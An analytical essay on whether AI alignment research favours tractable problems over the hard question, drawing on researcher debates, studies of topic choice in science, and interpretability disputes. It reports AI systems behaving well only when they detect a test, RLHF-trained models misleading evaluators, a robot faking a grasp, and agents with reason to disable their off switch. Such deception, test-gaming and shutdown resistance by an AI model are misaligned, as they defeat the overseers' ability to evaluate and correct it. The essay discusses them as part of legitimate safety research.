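Neither Alice nor Bob avoids anything in this story, and Alice gave the hard problem a fair try. The story does assume that Bob's results are useless. One reader commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment* called this assumption "massively overconfident", because the theoretical objections to debate and ELK don't rule out a patchwork of imperfect methods. But selection would favour Bob just as much if debate turned out to be the right approach.

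Selection also affects which ideas spread. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth replied that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. Gao answered that the same had long been true of research on making AI more capable. Many academics disliked the language model GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed the paper on scaling laws, which described how models improve with size. That research recovered because larger models visibly worked better, but researchers can't so easily demonstrate the value of a neglected idea about controlling superhuman systems.

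Wentworth treats the interest of AI companies as a special case of selection. In his hypothetical, Sam runs an AI company and wants to be first to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), but he also needs a safety strategy. He meets two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and that nobody can race to AGI safely. The other holds a view that, on a generous reading, might make racing acceptable. Sam adopts the second view, and the version that spreads through his company is friendlier to racing than the original. He may only want to look responsible, or he may be honestly worried and bad at noticing his own motives. Either way, he decides which view of the risk helps people get jobs.

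One reviewer who disagreed with most of the post still accepted that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. However, not all of their leaders sound reassuring. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field's research, lists public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from the leaders of five large companies, ranging from about 0% to 25%. An alarming view can still be convenient for a company if it implies that the company should keep competing to build AI.

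Flinching is the last of the three causes. Once Carol has turned back from sensor tampering, she can find reasons to do the easier work. She may add a simplifying assumption and say the problem is impossible without it, or say the easier version will still bring some useful progress. She may say her work only has to cover near-term AI systems, which will then solve the harder problems. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about whether her work helps with superintelligence, because the people around her act as if the work is useful.

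In the most common case, researchers feel little or no discomfort before settling on a tractable problem. Someone who joins a group where everybody works on debate, and who never hears about sensor tampering, will end up doing the same work as Carol without feeling any.

Wentworth's claim that researchers always find another rationalisation is hard to refute, but one reader argued that if so much of the work is useless, Wentworth should be able to convince the people doing it. The reader thought it would be surprising if these researchers flinched from the valid arguments against every kind of useless work.

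Wentworth answered that the people he talks to usually accept the particular flaw he points out but still believe their research is valuable, perhaps as part of a larger solution or as a step towards something better. He added that it is hard to make research fit into a larger solution that nobody has described, and that these researchers have not done the work needed to make theirs fit.

This answer improves the theory because it predicts what people will say when someone criticises their work. But a researcher whose work really is a useful part of a larger solution would say the same thing, so we would need the test for retreat to tell the two apart. Another reader recalled that, some years earlier, people had openly said that the real problems were too difficult, that they needed to eat, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related. Those people had left the hard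 problem without rationalising their choice.

### How much selection can do alone

In a simple model, selection could produce a large drift toward easy work even if no researcher retreated from hard problems. Suppose 100 people enter the field each year, and half start on hard work. Suppose also that 20% of the people doing hard work are still doing it the next year, compared with 80% of those doing easy work. These rates are invented, but they fit the story of Alice and Bob.

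If A people join a group each year and a fraction s of its members stay on, the group stops growing at A/(1 − s), when as many people leave as arrive. If hard and easy work each attract 50 newcomers a year, but only 20% of people stay on in hard work each year compared with 80% in easy work, the group doing hard work levels off at 50/0.8 = 62.5 people and the group doing easy work at 50/0.2 = 250. Only 20% of the field then does hard work, although half the newcomers chose it.

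Now suppose that 30% of the people who start on hard work flinch and switch to easy work at once. Each year 35 people then enter hard work and 65 enter easy work, so the groups settle at 43.75 and 325 people, and the share of hard work falls to about 12%. Flinching has less effect without selection. If people stayed in both kinds of work at the same 80% rate, the share of hard work would be 35%, and 60% of the people who start on hard work would have to flinch to bring it down to 20%.

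| What happens | People doing hard work | People doing easy work | Share of hard work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection or flinching | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Flinching only | 175 | 325 | 35% |
| Selection only | 62.5 | 250 | 20% |
| Selection and flinching | 43.75 | 325 | 12% |
| Selection, and everyone who gives up hard work moves to easy work | 62.5 | 500 | 11% |
| Selection, and half the newcomers copy the existing field | 37 | 351 | 10% |

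Nobody flinches in the last two cases, yet the hard problem has an even smaller share of the field than it does with selection and flinching together. In one, people who give up on the hard problem stay in the field, more or less as Alice did. In the other, half the newcomers choose the hard problem at a rate equal to its current share of the field, while the other half still split evenly between hard and tractable work. So if we learned that about a tenth of alignment researchers worked on the hard problem, we would know almost nothing about whether flinching had played a part.

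Newcomers' early choices are more informative. If people left hard work at a steady rate, about 13% of those who started it would be gone after a month. If 30% also switched at once, about 39% would be gone. Alice's version of selection predicts even fewer early departures than the steady rate does, since it took her a few months to find out that she was making no progress. Somebody could record what newcomers plan to work on before they start, then check what they are working on after a month and after a year.

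A rush of early departures wouldn't prove that people had flinched, though, because some might realise within a week that they lack the mathematics. Never starting on the hard problem wouldn't prove it either. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered theoretical work on alignment and then more or less declared defeat, which convinced many people that any approach of that kind was doomed. A newcomer who hears this and chooses to work on debate instead may be trusting MIRI's judgement rather than flinching.

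In the model, selection alone also means that 80% of the people doing hard work are in their first year, compared with 20% of those doing easy work. After four years, only one in 625 people who started on hard work is still doing it, compared with about 41% of those who started on easy work. Another commenter noted that Einstein took about ten years to get from a first inkling to a finished theory. If the hard question needs that kind of persistence, the loss of experienced people may harm work on it more than its small share of the field does.

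The number of newcomers is not constant. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen roughly 20-fold in three years. The number of places may not have risen as much, but a fast-growing field contains many people whom selection has not yet pushed out. If intake grew by 20% a year, selection alone would give hard work a share of about 29% instead of 20%. Flinching alone would still give 35%, because it happens on arrival. Growth therefore makes newcomers' first choices matter more.

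It also moves some of the selection to the admissions stage. MATS's acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. If its mentors prefer applicants who already have a finished project, they will accept Bob and reject Alice before either has spent a year in the field. A survey of the people admitted would then make it look as if newcomers preferred easy work.

### Topic choice in other sciences

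Safe work is better rewarded in fields besides alignment, too. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) used about 6.5 million abstracts to study how biomedical researchers choose which chemicals to investigate together. In papers from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals repeated a link already in the literature, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature.

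Riskier papers, once published, were cited more on average. Papers with no new links received 8.38 citations, papers with a new link 11.00 and papers with a new chemical 12.90. For a scientist who cares only about citations and publishes 90% of their safe projects, looking for a new link would be the better choice only if at least 69% of such projects led to a paper. For new chemicals, the figure is 59%. Foster and colleagues doubt that the real chances are that good, so a scientist who wanted citations would do best to choose safe projects.

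They couldn't check this, because failed projects leave no papers. The published record therefore doesn't separate what scientists choose to try from what works, just as a count of alignment papers would include Bob's toy results and leave out Alice's months on ELK. New links also aren't necessarily important. Still, the proportion of new links in the literature stayed about the same between 1983 and 2008, even though the number of untried links for every known one rose from 22 to 188.

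Scientists also took more risks than citations alone would justify, and winners of major prizes took more than most. Foster and colleagues think the hope of extraordinary success explains this. Alignment researchers have a similar reason to take risks if they believe solving the hard problem could prevent a catastrophe, so they may not choose problems based on career incentives alone.

Research on human genes gives better evidence that people study what is easy to study. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of genes to predict how many papers had been published on each one. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, and using just 15 of the features gave 0.61. These included the gene's length and the amount of its protein in a standard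 laboratory cell line. Scientists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods.

Researchers also kept concentrating on the same genes. The 16% of genes they had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Funding followed much the same pattern. Stoeger and colleagues built a model from gene features and the history of research on related genes in other animals, and its predictions of spending by the US National Institutes of Health had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending. Adding thousands of known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43.

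Popular genes were three to five times as likely as other genes to show signs of medical or biological importance, but the most studied genes received about 13 times as much attention as the least studied. These two ratios don't measure the same thing, and a gene that is four times as likely to matter could deserve more than four times the work. Some features that make a gene easy to study, such as how badly people cope with mutations in it, may also make it important. Still, Stoeger and colleagues make a good case that popular genes get much more attention than their importance explains. They also warn that junior scientists may take a career risk by choosing a little-studied gene.

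Experiments that test thousands of genes at once often produce hits among the little-studied ones. A later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, reports that researchers shift their attention to well-known genes while summarising and writing up their results, and that subsequent research doesn't correct this. The narrowing therefore begins before any referee sees the paper, though the researchers may well be guessing what referees will want. It looks more like individual choice than the kind of selection that removed Alice, but nobody asked these researchers how they felt about the unfamiliar genes.

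Urgency may not change such habits quickly. According to *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, researchers were still ignoring genes that large experiments had linked to the disease unless they had been popular before the pandemic. It was too early to tell how many of the neglected genes mattered. But if a pandemic didn't immediately redirect biologists, we shouldn't assume that worry about AI takeover will redirect alignment researchers.

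A good result can keep everyone from finding a better one. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Everyone picks a project, learns what all the chosen projects are worth, and then picks again. People who pick the same project each earn its full value. If they don't know any project's value at the start, they spread out over all five, and each can expect to earn about 14.6 over the two rounds.

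Now suppose they know from the start that one project is worth 6. Taking it twice earns 12. Someone who tries an unknown project alone can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, or 11.4 in total. So all five take the known project twice, and nobody finds a project worth 15. If they had agreed to explore the other four projects together, each could have expected about 14.9. They miss this gain because each person, in deciding whether to explore, ignores how much the others would learn.

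Hoelzemann and colleagues then had 180 people play a similar game, in which gems lay hidden behind five mountains. When players knew from the start where a medium-value gem was, the share of the other mountains they explored was 38.6 percentage points lower. Their groups earned about 5% less and were 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one. The effect weakened in versions of the game where a mountain stopped paying if more than three people chose it, and disappeared when only one person could profit from each mountain.

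The same thing seems to happen in medicine. A 1982 study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. Researchers followed this lead for years before finding in 1999 that a different gene, ABCA1, was responsible. Across thousands of diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than those with only weak leads. The promising gene delayed a breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. Diseases with promising early leads might differ in other ways, so Hoelzemann and colleagues also used the fact that genes shared with mice are cheaper to study, which makes some early discoveries partly a matter of luck. They found the same effect.

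This is probably the best evidence that a streetlight effect doesn't require discomfort, since it arises in the model even when everyone is perfectly rational. A method that makes today's AI systems behave fairly well could have the same effect in alignment. Alignment researchers may be even less inclined to explore than the players were, because a player who tries a mountain always learns what is behind it, while a researcher may spend a year on ELK without learning what it has to offer.

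Mathematics contributes to the drift in economics, which might surprise Wentworth. Akerlof (2020), in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, argues that economists reward "hard" (precise) work and so neglect important topics that they can only approach in a "soft" way. In the slides for an earlier talk, *Sins of Omission*, Akerlof (2017) blames a narrow idea of scientific method, as simple models and statistical analysis, for drawing attention towards problems that are easy to pursue. Akerlof bases the argument on experience of the profession rather than measurement. But if it is right, difficult mathematics about AI systems can also draw researchers away from a vague question that matters more, when the mathematics is easier to judge.

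### Whether alignment has drifted

These studies show that drift would be unsurprising in alignment, but not that it has happened. We would need to know how the field's work has changed over time to establish that, and the available figures mostly describe a single year.

In its review, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time workers were "in some sense" working on iterative alignment in 2025. Training teams at most AI companies do this work, which nudges models towards better behaviour by optimising what they produce. Between 10 and 50 people worked on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. At the five large companies in the review, safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at best and less than 1% at worst. OpenAI had no public alignment agenda and had named no successor to its Superalignment team, which it had set up to work on controlling superhuman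 systems.

This fits the complaint, but the figure for iterative alignment depends on whom we count. If 50 people work on the hard question and 300 on other safety research, the hard question has 14% of the field. If we also count 500 people who train commercial models to behave well, its share drops to 6%, though nobody has changed what they do. The difference comes from the old confusion over whether "alignment" includes that training.

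Arb Research's review includes 18 outputs each for iterative alignment and unlearning, although at least ten times as many people work on iterative alignment. Companies may publish less of their work, and the review includes only a selection of outputs. Funding figures are even harder to find. The review lists most of the industry as funders of iterative alignment, and charities, governments and companies as funders of unlearning, but gives no amounts.

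Sorting the work by topic doesn't settle the question either. *Evals* (2025), on the companion website to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists 34 papers on testing what models can do. That is about as many as it lists for four other kinds of test combined (13 on how well models act by themselves, 11 on whether they understand their own situation, 6 on weapons knowledge and 5 on progress towards general intelligence). Critics might take this as support, since testing what a model can do is usually a well-structured task.

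Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 research agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 on corrigibility, the problem of keeping a capable system willing to accept correction or shutdown. Critics have long listed both as hard problems, so at face value these numbers are evidence against the complaint that the field avoids such problems. But the count treats an agenda with two people the same as one with fifty, and an agenda can target a problem without making progress on it.

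These counts have a streetlight problem too. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and admits that it tries to include early, unclear work but will "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone can already write a paper about. Alice's months on ELK would probably not appear. If half the field were quietly stuck on the hard question, it could therefore still look as if nearly everyone was doing something easier. The review also reorganised its categories between 2024 and 2025, so it is hard to follow a topic from one year to the next.

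Researchers' impressions differ too much to substitute for a proper survey. One commenter on Wentworth's post had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority were doing something tractable or comfortable. Another thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem, but expected people outside their circle to do worse. Both may be right about the people they know. A proper survey would have to include people outside such circles, including those who had left the field, and ask what they first tried as well as what they do now.

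Some changes of direction have a public explanation. In 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, who study what happens inside AI models, reported negative results from sparse autoencoders, a method for finding features in a network. They gave the method a lower priority and published a paper calling for a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability. Giving a method lower priority after testing it is what we would expect from people allocating their time sensibly, though a critic could see it as drift.

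It also matters whether the number of people working on the hard question is falling or only their share of the field. In the model, selection leaves 62.5 people on hard work no matter how many others join the field to do something easier, while flinching cuts that number to about 44. If companies hired thousands more people for iterative alignment, the share would fall sharply, but work on the hard question might not suffer unless newcomers began to copy the majority. MIRI's retreat from theory suggests that the number is falling. But Wentworth himself describes the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as mostly seeing ways into the hard problems, and says many were working on those problems and making progress.

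## Whether the tractable work bears on the hard question

Researchers' drift toward easier problems would do little harm if that work also helped with the hard question. Critics call the work inconsequential, meaning that it would not change the outcome for AI systems far more capable than today's. A method that stops chatbots from inventing facts could help millions of people and still be inconsequential in this sense.

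### How to test the charge

Work on today's systems might change that outcome in several ways. It might produce a method that keeps working as systems become more capable, or one that stops working but teaches researchers something they need for a better method. It might also expose a danger early enough for a company to hold back a release. The charge is true of a piece of work only if it does none of these things.

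Nobody can check this on a superhuman system, but testing a method on successive generations of models is a rough substitute. Suppose a team builds a lie detector that catches 90% of the lies today's models tell. The team could leave it unchanged and let outsiders try it on each new generation. If it catches 88% and then 85%, the method seems to carry over fairly well. If it catches 60% and then 20%, that supports the critics. Retraining the detector each time would instead test whether the team can keep up.

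A good result would not settle the matter, because the most pessimistic critics expect methods to work for a while and then fail suddenly.

### Why Soares and Yudkowsky expect little to carry over

Soares expects a sudden failure partly by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and people's desires served that end well for most of human history, until people became clever enough to invent contraception. Soares thinks an AI system will likewise become capable enough that it stops pursuing the goals its training seemed to give it. He adds that people owe many of their abilities to culture, not genes. An AI system might also gain many of its abilities outside training, where its developers could not correct it step by step.

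This is why he is unimpressed by proposals such as training AI systems to be truthful. He thinks nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at any goal after such a leap, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Truthfulness is harder to define than diamond, which is just carbon atoms in a certain lattice, because it involves what people understand and which omissions are honest. So the proposal assumes a solution to the harder problem of keeping a system aimed at a goal, and adds the difficulty of defining truthfulness.

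Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that solving problems in safe, weak systems will not save us. Developers can't train a system by letting it try to kill people and marking it down when it succeeds. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope that its good behaviour lasts. Some problems may not show up in the weak system. For example, a system can pretend to be aligned only if it understands its situation. Yudkowsky reasons that if this pretence appears about as early as the typical problem, about half the problems of superintelligence will appear only after it.

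Researchers can try to produce such problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this could help if they foresee all the dangerous problems, produce each one, and find solutions that still work on the real thing. If there are ten such problems and researchers have an independent 90% chance of dealing with each, their chance of dealing with all ten is only about 35%.

Both arguments depend on a large gap between the last system that people can safely study and the first dangerous one. Many alignment researchers expect abilities to grow more gradually, so that each generation is a fair model of the next. Gradual growth helps only if people notice when a method fails and repair it. Without repairs, a method with a 95% chance of still working in each new generation has about a 60% chance of lasting through ten.

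Soares's review is also less damning than the complaint it supports. While writing it, he was "slightly pleasantly surprised" by how many research directions had some bearing on the hard problem. He fully supports interpretability work, though he expects it to solve the problem only if it succeeds wildly. He mostly objects to how many hours go into everything else.

He also says he would start to think the odds were good if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated plans, each of which would solve a large part of the problem if it worked. He would think so even if he doubted every plan. If each plan had a 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 87% with a hundred independent plans and about 10% with five. Most tractable projects are not independent, because they all depend on the assumption that future systems will resemble today's and would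 all fail if it were wrong.

### The case for working where progress is possible

Some defenders of tractable work deny that it is a distraction. In a review written about a year after *The Field of AI Alignment* appeared, one reader argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. Suppose solving the hard problem would prevent ten times as much harm as solving an easier one, but a researcher has a 1% chance of solving it and a 30% chance of solving the easier one. The easier problem is then three times as good a use of their time.

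The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the chance of preventing harm, and researchers can usually see only the chance of getting results. Wentworth's Bob had an excellent chance of getting results. The reply therefore works only for someone who already has a reason to think the results matter.

Which question to work on also depends on how many people already work on each. If each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of progress, one more person in a field of 500 adds a fiftieth of what they would add in a field of 10. The crowded question would then have to be 50 times as good in other respects to be the better choice, which is possible if the ten people are making no progress.

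Leo Gao replied that most work in any field is poor, and warned that critics of alignment research could be repeating a mistake from the history of AI. When neural networks began to do well with language, some researchers from older traditions insisted that the networks learned only surface patterns and missed the essence of language. They could always say that the latest advance didn't address the real problem, but this became harder to believe as the advances continued.

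Wentworth answered by asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant after researchers had solved the rest of the problem and several things had changed in unpredictable ways. He thinks most work on today's models fails this test, but he made an exception for interpretability. He wrote that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if we had about ten times as much time as we seem to have. So at least part of his disagreement is about speed, and a researcher who expects powerful AI later than Wentworth does could accept his standards and still reject his conclusion.

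A second reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* found much of the post insightful but thought that people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without directly trying to solve the hard problem. Richard Ngo makes a similar point about Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before coming up with them.

However, we remember Newton and Darwin because their curiosity paid off, and have forgotten most of the people whose curiosity led nowhere. One reader also objected that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. Ngo answered that AI researchers had largely put aside their curiosity about how thinking works and pursued better scores instead. If Ngo is right, this defence doesn't cover much of the tractable work in alignment, since a researcher who picks a project because it comes with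 a convenient benchmark isn't following their curiosity either.

The remaining reply, made in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, is that basically all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often the result of "dumb hacks and intuitions", and that people will probably align AI systems in much the same way. This is a strong argument against trying to settle everything on paper. But people who built better language models could see whether the text improved. ELK offers no such check, because the translator and the human simulator earn the same score.

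### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability researchers have argued in public about which kind of work bears on the hard question. A neural network has a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts until the network does its task well. As the network processes text, it produces more numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability uses both sets of numbers to explain what the network does. Researchers pursuing its ambitious form aim to reverse-engineer the whole network, as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Someone who could do this for the vault's reporter could see directly whether it was a translator or a simulator.

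Neel Nanda, one of the founders of interpretability, leads a team in the field at Google DeepMind. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reported in 2025 that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Late that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that Nanda's team had given up on complete reverse-engineering and would work on specific problems that need solving before AGI arrives.

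The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it thought it was in one. Jack Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic computed a "steering vector" for awareness of being tested from the difference in the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the vector while the model was running, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

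Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features. The team judged its progress by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals. The match improved, but nobody could say how close it had to be or what an imperfect match meant. The team learned more by testing the tool on practical tasks. They had predicted that detectors built from a few features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The tool was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals inside a model that indicate whether it has any information about a given person or place.

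The team now recommends starting with a goal for future systems, such as stopping them from behaving differently when tested, and then choosing a "proxy task" on a current model. If success at the task wouldn't make researchers believe they had moved closer to the goal, they should choose another. They should also try the simplest methods first. Researchers who prefer to explore can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they think they've found.

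Within days, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argued the other side by analogy with fixing software. A programmer who changes settings until a program works again has no idea when it will next break, while one who understands the fault can tell which future changes are dangerous. Gao thinks alignment researchers need that kind of understanding because AGI will probably look very different from today's models.

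Gao's evidence concerns circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team tests such a circuit by replacing all activity outside it with average values and checking whether the behaviour persists.

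The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model, while Gao's team trained new models to be easy to explain. Gao also acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the strictest proposed measures of understanding, so researchers must use weaker ones. The next target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, but Gao admits that complete understanding of neural networks may be impossible.

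One commenter thought that certainly no human could be sure of the answer to even one question about a network, because that would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in it that could make the answer wrong, and no one can hold that much detail in mind. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach by pointing to a weakness in the pragmatic one. Using a detector to improve a model encourages the model to hide what the detector looks for, whereas real understanding might let developers correct the fault at its source.

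Both sides want regular feedback from experiments, but they disagree about how to judge the work. Google DeepMind would judge even the ambitious work by whether it helps with useful tasks, while Gao would judge it by whether the explanations are true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, sides with Gao and calls the idea of measuring interpretability by its results on chosen tasks "quietly broken".

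The Sonnet result clearly had some consequence, since it showed that a test people relied on had stopped working. But the 8% figure is less certain than it looks, because the vector might contain something that causes misbehaviour by itself, in which case the model might never have misbehaved without it. Google DeepMind doubts this but says researchers have to check for it. With a superhuman system, they might have no independent way to check, and would then need something closer to the understanding Gao wants.

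As of 2026, neither approach has replaced the other. Arb Research estimated that 30 to 60 people were working on pragmatic interpretability by the end of 2025. Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability have continued too, and were holding workshops by the middle of 2026. *AlgZoo*, a collection published in January 2026, indicates how far they have to go. Its subtitle is "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters", whereas GPT-1 had about 117 million.

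Nanda's team seems to pass the test for retreat, because it tried the harder method, explained why the results disappointed it, and named findings that would change its mind about a project. The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up, since it has abandoned complete reverse-engineering but still aims to make AGI go well. Whether it chose correctly depends on how much time is left, because complete understanding may come too late to be useful, but a pragmatic method may stop working without warning.

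There is also a danger that interpretability will have large, harmful effects. Soares worried that it would make AI more capable long before it was good enough to help with the hard problem. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field by listing improvements it has led to, and most of these made AI more capable. They include a record-setting image classifier in 2013 and better designs for language models.

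### Whether small improvements add up

In the discussion of the pragmatic approach, Ngo complained that "everyone sure seems to have given up" and that large parts of the field were no longer even trying to solve misalignment. Ngo later said that some people mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, while others make models safer through engineering but learn nothing fundamental about intelligence. Ngo wanted more scientific work that would let people know in advance whether a method will succeed.

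Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that many people simply believe that a lot of modest measures can greatly reduce the risk. Nearly all progress in the world happens that way, in Shah's view. Shah also argued that in complicated situations the chance of success usually follows an S-shaped curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. One standard version is

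p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where p is the chance that things go well and x is how well prepared we are. If p is now 50%, raising x by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points. If p is 1%, the same improvement adds only 0.1 points.

On this view, no one can tell from a piece of tractable work alone whether it is inconsequential, because that depends on how difficult alignment is. Two researchers could agree on exactly what a lie detector does, and one could still value it 25 times as highly as the other. This may be why arguments about particular projects rarely persuade anyone.

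Ngo doesn't fit the pattern, however. Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%, near the steep part of Shah's curve, but still doubts that engineering reliably helps, because it might as easily do harm, for instance by making dangerous systems easier to sell. Shah accepts that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but expects the total effect to be clearly positive. The curve can't settle this disagreement, which is about whether the work raises x at all.

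### Leaving the hard part to later AI

*The Field of AI Alignment* treats the hope that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problems as a rationalisation. Relying on those systems could also be a sensible plan, and the events of 2026 have made it much more plausible than when Wentworth wrote.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for any person to check, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so nobody had to trust Claude or understand how it had found the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib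 communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community certified it as correct the next day.

That makes proof an unusually good task to hand over. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. Alignment researchers have no formal statement for ELK, let alone for what an aligned superintelligence would be.

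AI's record on less clearly defined research is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

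Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is worrying because models might one day review alignment research.

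*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested the choice of experiments and found very different results. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 decided what to try and what to conclude while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. So it would be rash to assume that AI will continue to lack research judgement. But efficiency can be measured only where someone can tell a better result from a worse one, and nobody can do that for the hard question.

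Suppose AI systems propose 100 solutions to an alignment problem, and five of them are sound. If reviewers accept 90% of the sound proposals and 20% of the others, they approve 4.5 sound proposals and 19 unsound ones on average, so only about one in five approved proposals is sound. With a proof checker that never accepts a false proof, every approved proposal would be sound. Better AI might raise the number of sound proposals, but it might also make the unsound ones more convincing.

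Soares also objects to plans that use one AI system to decode another. A system able to understand a superhuman mind might have to be so capable that people would already need to have aligned it. Such plans therefore need a period in which AI is good enough to do the research but still weak enough for present methods to control. Nobody knows whether there will be such a period, or how long it would last.

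Some tractable work becomes more important if AI systems can later help answer the hard question. Methods that keep near-term systems honest would matter even if they fail completely on superintelligence, because they would only have to work until a better method arrived. Progress in turning the vague parts of alignment into statements a computer could check would also matter, because AI systems are already very good at solving problems stated that way.

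### Two track records

Learning from human feedback is a major success of tractable alignment work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A model learned to predict the answers, and the robot then trained to score well with that model. A backflip is hard to describe in code, but the robot learned to do one from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

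Five years later, the same idea made language models far more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Companies later used the method in chatbots around the world.

Critics worry that training on human feedback can reward a model for fooling its evaluators, and this weakness was there from the start. OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 work describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. This is a small version of the problem of the diamond in the vault, which Christiano and colleagues described four years later in their work on ELK. In *Language Models Learn to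 Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues similarly found that the training made language models better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at getting the answer right.

MIRI worked on foundations directly. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) asks how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. An agent that values finishing its task more than being switched off has a reason to disable the switch, while one that values being switched off more has a reason to press the switch itself. The paper tries to balance the two and concludes that none of its proposals meets all the requirements. Yudkowsky has since written that MIRI "tried and failed" to find a formula for such an agent.

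MIRI's wider programme did not go well either, by its own account. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and prioritised policy and public communication over it. Soares had estimated that, at the previous decade's pace, research like this would take a century to produce an adequate understanding of minds.

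The two records are hard to compare fairly. Thousands of people and some of the world's richest companies have worked on learning from feedback, while Soares puts the number pursuing MIRI's kind of question at three to six. His guess of a century of work at that size is 300 to 600 person-years, which 50 people could complete in 6 to 12 years if the work divided evenly, though research rarely does. Still, MIRI's failure is much weaker evidence that the hard question is hopeless than it would be if thousands had tried.

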